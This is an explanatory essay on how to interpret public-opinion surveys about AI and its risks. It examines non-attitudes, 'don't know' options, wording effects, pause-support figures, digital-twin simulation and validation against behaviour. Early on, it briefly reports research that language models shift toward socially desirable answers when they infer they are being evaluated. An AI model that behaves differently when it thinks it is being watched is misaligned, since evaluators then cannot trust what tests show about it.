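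Models also avoid answers that people find embarrassing or offensive. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites research that found models lean towards socially desirable answers when they infer that they are being evaluated, and that newer models do so more. Westwood's program never agreed with two questionnaire items about wanting to see society collapse, whoever it was pretending to be. A simulated poll would probably also miss surprising results such as the German public's mild rating of "AI destroys humanity".

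Predicting individuals is harder still. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each member of a US panel from that person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

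That correlation sets a limit on how much simulation can add to a real survey. Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 people, creates a twin for each and for a huge number of others, and uses the 1,000 pairs to correct the twins' errors. The best combined estimate is as precise as a survey of

1,000 / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between people and twins. With a correlation of 0.2, the twins are worth about 42 extra respondents. With 0.7, they would be worth about 960. The correction also requires the 1,000 people to represent the public, so it cannot rescue a survey of newsletter readers.

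Language models have the most difficulty simulating answers to new questions, and scenario surveys consist mostly of new questions. A model's training data probably include many reports that most people want AI to be carefully managed, so the model can reproduce that finding. But the data include no poll about a future in which AI does the office work and its owners fund a monthly income. The polls they do include may also be out of date.

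The campaign group could still use a model before its survey opens, for example to find ambiguous sentences in the 2040 scenario. The model's mistakes would do little harm at that stage, because people will answer the final version and the average will include only their answers.

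## Checking what the answers measure

Suppose the campaign group shows the 2040 scenario to a random sample of real people instead of its newsletter readers, and again gets an average rating of 34. The group still doesn't know whether those people already had a view of that future or made one up because a pollster asked. Four checks would help. The group could ask the same people again, compare the rating with other measures of the same view, look at what people do, and change the scenario to see whether the result holds.

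### Asking the same people again

Political scientists call an answer that someone makes up on the spot a non-attitude. The term comes from Philip Converse. His best-known evidence, published in 1964, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers two years apart matched about as poorly as answers four years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that most of the others answered as if they were tossing a coin.

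His model gives a simple calculation. If a share s of respondents have a firm view on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2.

If 80% of people repeat their answer, s is 60%, so 40% of the sample has no opinion, although only 20% changed their answer. A third interview can test the model. About half of the people who switched between the first two interviews should switch back if they are answering at random, but most should keep their new answer if they really changed their minds.

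Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same instability in people who do have firm views. Someone with a settled fear of unemployment might read "AI systems do most of the office work" as a disaster one month and as a shorter working week the next. If clearer wording makes answers more consistent, the original wording was the problem; otherwise, the campaign group should report that many people haven't made up their minds.

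Polling a new sample each time can't replace this check, because opposite changes in opinion can cancel out in the total. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. This pattern suggests that some respondents were expressing their feelings about the politicians and companies associated with AI more than their views of the technology.

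### "Don't know" and time to think

A "not sure" option can show how many people have no opinion to report. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 2% were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but 29% were unsure about his handling of AI policy. The same people answered both questions, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the gap.

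Later that month, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 31% approved of Trump on AI and 67% disapproved, which leaves only about 2% without an answer.

| Trump's handling of AI | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure or no answer | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
| AP-NORC | 31% | 67% | 2% | 32% |

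The samples and wording also differed, but the balance of opinion is similar in both polls. A pollster who reports that two-thirds of the country disapproves is probably correct that more people disapprove than approve, but probably overstates how many have thought about the issue.

More people may be forming a view of AI in general. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 11% of respondents in March had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, down from 18% in April 2025. The share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points, to 55%, while "more good" fell by four. The seven-point fall in people without an opinion is therefore equal to most of the rise in "more harm" answers. In the poll's trend for education, the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%.

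One argument against offering "don't know" is that some people apparently choose it to avoid thinking about a question they could have answered. Jon Krosnick and his colleagues found in 2002 that people who put little effort into a survey were especially likely to choose the option, and that leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. The campaign group could offer it, ask those who choose it which way they lean, and report the two kinds of answer separately.

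Deliberation takes longer and costs far more. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers again. A large shift suggests that people had given their first answers little thought, though a good new argument can also move someone who had thought hard. A follow-up some months later helps to distinguish these cases, since considered opinions should last. The audience at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed had chosen to come and heard an advocate first, so the shift in its answers is weaker evidence that the first answers had little thought behind them.

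Even a perfect deliberative poll measures what the public might think after a weekend of study. A politician who wants to know how people will vote next month needs the answers they gave before studying, however little thought went into them.

### Five surveys that agree on direction

If different questions about the same view give similar results, those results can't all be due to the wording of one question. Roser (2026) applied this test in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, using five surveys from 2026, each with a random sample of US adults.

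The share of positive answers varied widely between polls. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were "more excited than concerned". Gallup also offered a middle answer and found 9% positive. Quinnipiac's March question had no middle answer, and 34% expected more good than harm. A journalist who compared Pew's 9% with Quinnipiac's 34% could report a large fall or rise in enthusiasm, depending on which poll came first.

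In all five surveys, negative views outnumbered positive ones, by nearly six to one in Pew's and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In an earlier wave of the fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years and 17% expected a positive one.

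Roser's title is still an overstatement. All five questions ask people to judge AI as a whole, or its effect on daily life or the country, and asking about a narrower subject can reverse the result. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. The five surveys do establish that Americans' overall opinion of AI was negative in 2026 and that wording alone doesn't explain it.

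### Four polls from one month

In September 2026, while leaders of AI companies were publicly warning about their own technology, four organisations asked Americans about it within about two weeks. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults by Public First for Politico. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds the share who saw little or no risk. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers a poll released on 30 September. The AP-NORC results, from 2,140 adults, appear in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

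| Subject | Pollster | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| Risk | Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Pace | AP-NORC | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
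| Action | Quinnipiac | What US AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Action | Politico | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The fourth organisation, CBS News, reports in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

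Quinnipiac's full question on worry was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser treats the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned as the share who believe there is a risk. The question doesn't measure that, because "concerned" is as ambiguous here as in YouGov's polls. Someone who is "not so concerned" may still believe there is a small risk.

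The Politico scale comes closer to measuring belief, but its labels mix probability ("almost certain") with size ("significant" and "moderate"). A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call that risk moderate or significant. If Public First used an opt-in panel, as many online pollsters do, some of the 17% who chose "almost certain" may have answered carelessly. Such panels can be badly wrong, and Roser mentions one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample.

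AP-NORC's 64% figure measures how people judge AI's current pace, not whether they support any policy. A respondent can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the government to intervene, or may fear that China would gain from a slowdown.

### How many Americans want a pause

Four recent polls that gave people a chance to support a halt produced figures from 30% to more than two-thirds.

| Poll | What people supported | Share |
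|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is already good enough | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

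The last two results come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, and Common Dreams, which reported the poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill.

The different answer options could explain the gap between the two lower figures, even if everyone held the same opinion in both polls. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow AI down, and 47% did. Politico's respondents had to choose a pause, continued development or neither. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group would choose Politico's pause, the remaining 18 points of Politico's pause figure could come from 38% of those who wanted to slow down (18/47).

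The higher figures come from proposals with conditions. Under the bill, the halt would last until a new federal regulator had set rules, so respondents who said yes may support the regulator, the ban, the pause or just some kind of action. The polls also surveyed different people on different dates. YouGov's two polls of April 2023 used identical wording, but their results differed by eight points, so the questions don't explain the whole range here.

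A campaign group could accurately quote any of the four figures. "Two-thirds of Americans want a pause" and "fewer than a third want AI companies to stop" are both defensible headlines, which is a good reason to print the answer options next to the number.

### Fears that people name themselves

All the questions so far describe the danger to the respondent. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, instead asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if the list includes AI, robots or computers, but "technology" is too vague to count.

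In four surveys of US adults on Prolific, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest wave. With 300 people per wave, the latest increase, nine points, is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real for the people Prolific reaches. The Observatory calls the method rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and it does not find the 24% very meaningful on its own.

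"Aware" is also a misleading label. As one reader pointed out, a person can know the arguments about AI well and still think that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to end humanity. The question measures whether AI comes to people's minds and ranks among the top three dangers they think of. AI's share could rise because people worry more about AI, or because they worry less about pandemics than in 2022.

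In a larger study in the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults for the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the population. These answers can be compared with prompted ones from 2023, when YouGov asked a similar question but gave people a list from which to choose up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
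|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly twice as many people chose AI from the list as named it themselves. The list's effect may be larger than that, because YouGov's respondents, who chose from the list, seem to have picked about two answers each, while most people in the Rethink Priorities study gave three. If YouGov's respondents had used a third choice in the same proportions as their first two, AI would have reached about 25%.

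Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it listed, while others may have thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly. A researcher could estimate how large each group is by asking people who chose AI only from the list whether they had considered it before, though those who feared looking silly might not admit it.

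Neither format measures how likely people think extinction is. The Observatory also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they didn't seem to see any such risk from AI. These answers fit Converse's description of non-attitudes.

The best question to ask therefore depends on what a pollster wants to know. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll measures how many people will endorse a worry that someone else describes. The open question better indicates which dangers people might raise in conversation, and so how far a campaign has reached.

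### From beliefs to priorities

Most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction don't treat AI as an urgent political issue, according to Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

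A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list of top issues, and only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. So about 7% of those who expect extinction listed AI (2/27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Knowing that a voter calls extinction likely therefore barely helps a campaign predict whether AI is one of that voter's top issues.

The 27% may not care, or many of them may not believe in the danger the way they believe rent is due on the first of the month. Some may also think the danger is real but distant, or that voting can't affect it. With only two places on the list, the cost of living can also easily push AI out. Jain and his colleagues argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast.

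### Comparing surveys with real votes

Listing a top issue is still only a survey answer. The best-known comparison between scenario surveys and behaviour comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet giving details about each applicant, such as country of origin, education and years in the country. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares how much each detail changed support in those votes and in a survey that showed a sample of Swiss citizens invented applicants with the same kinds of details.

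The match was close, especially in the conjoint version that showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects on average. A short vignette about a single applicant was less accurate, so the format affected how well answers predicted behaviour even though the decision was the same.

The study is encouraging for researchers who vary the features of a scenario. It gives less reason to trust the overall percentage in support, because a survey can correctly estimate how much a detail raises or lowers support while getting the overall level wrong. The Swiss survey was also tested under favorable conditions, since the real ballot posed nearly the same question, with nearly the same information, about a decision that voters knew well.

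Ratings of AI's future have not passed a comparable test. Brauner and colleagues, Fors Connolly and colleagues, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not compare their respondents' answers with votes, donations or purchases. Their results are evidence of what people say about possible futures, but it is unclear how well those answers predict behavior.

The evidence closest to behaviour gives reason to doubt that people will do what they say. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The 43% may have been sincere, since signing takes effort and people forget, but a campaign that relied on their answers would get far fewer signatures than it expected.

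Whether people use AI products is a poor test of whether they worry about AI. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users are worried about the technology. A clerk may use a chatbot every day because the office requires it, and worry more because it works well. A behaviour used to check a survey answer has to involve the same choice as the question, as it did in Switzerland.

Local votes on data centres might come closest to a real-world check on the survey answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly oppose them. Before such a vote, researchers could show residents the official description of the project, randomly varying details such as jobs, water use and electricity prices. They could later compare the effects of those details on residents' answers with vote results across several towns. But this would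 test opinions about data centres and their local effects, and a resident who votes against one because of its noise may still welcome the future described in the 2040 scenario.

For a more direct test, the campaign group could give each respondent a $5 bonus to keep or divide between organisations that want to slow AI down and ones that want to speed it up. If people who rated the automated future low donated no differently from those who rated it high, the rating would seem a poor guide to what they want. Small donations are also an imperfect measure, because some people always keep the money and others donate to please the researcher.

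### Changing the scenario

An opinion about AI's future should also help to predict a person's answers to scenarios they haven't seen yet. The AI Policy Institute ran a similar test with policies in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When US voters chose between options for advanced AI, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose the options itself, so a proposal it left out might have won. The result does show that the preference for standards didn't depend on comparing them with a single unpopular alternative.

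A harder version of the question would include a drawback. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. For people who already think AI is moving too fast, though, a slowdown is a benefit. Asking about higher prices or a later cancer treatment would be a stronger test of support.

Voters are more negative about AI's effect on some subjects than on others, so their answer about one can be a poor guide to their answer about another. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which voters said by a margin of 50 points that AI hurts privacy more than it helps. The margin was 35 points for job creation, 15 for the national economy and only four for voters' own lives.

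Missing details can also change the answer. In the discussion of *The Argument*'s poll, the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that support for a universal basic income depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000. The campaign group's scenario has the same gap, since it promises every adult "a monthly income" without saying how much. If the average rating rises from 34 to 50 when the group names a generous sum, the original 34 partly measured visitors' guesses about the amount.

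The group can make the test more exact by holding back one version of a scenario and predicting its result. In the invented example with four policies, 70% supported a cap on office automation with a monthly income, 50% the cap alone and 56% the income alone. Suppose the group had tested only these three. If the two features simply add up, support for a policy with neither should be

50 + 56 − 70 = 36%.

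The figure in the example was 24%, so the prediction was 12 points too high. A group that trusted its three results would have overestimated support for leaving automation alone by half.
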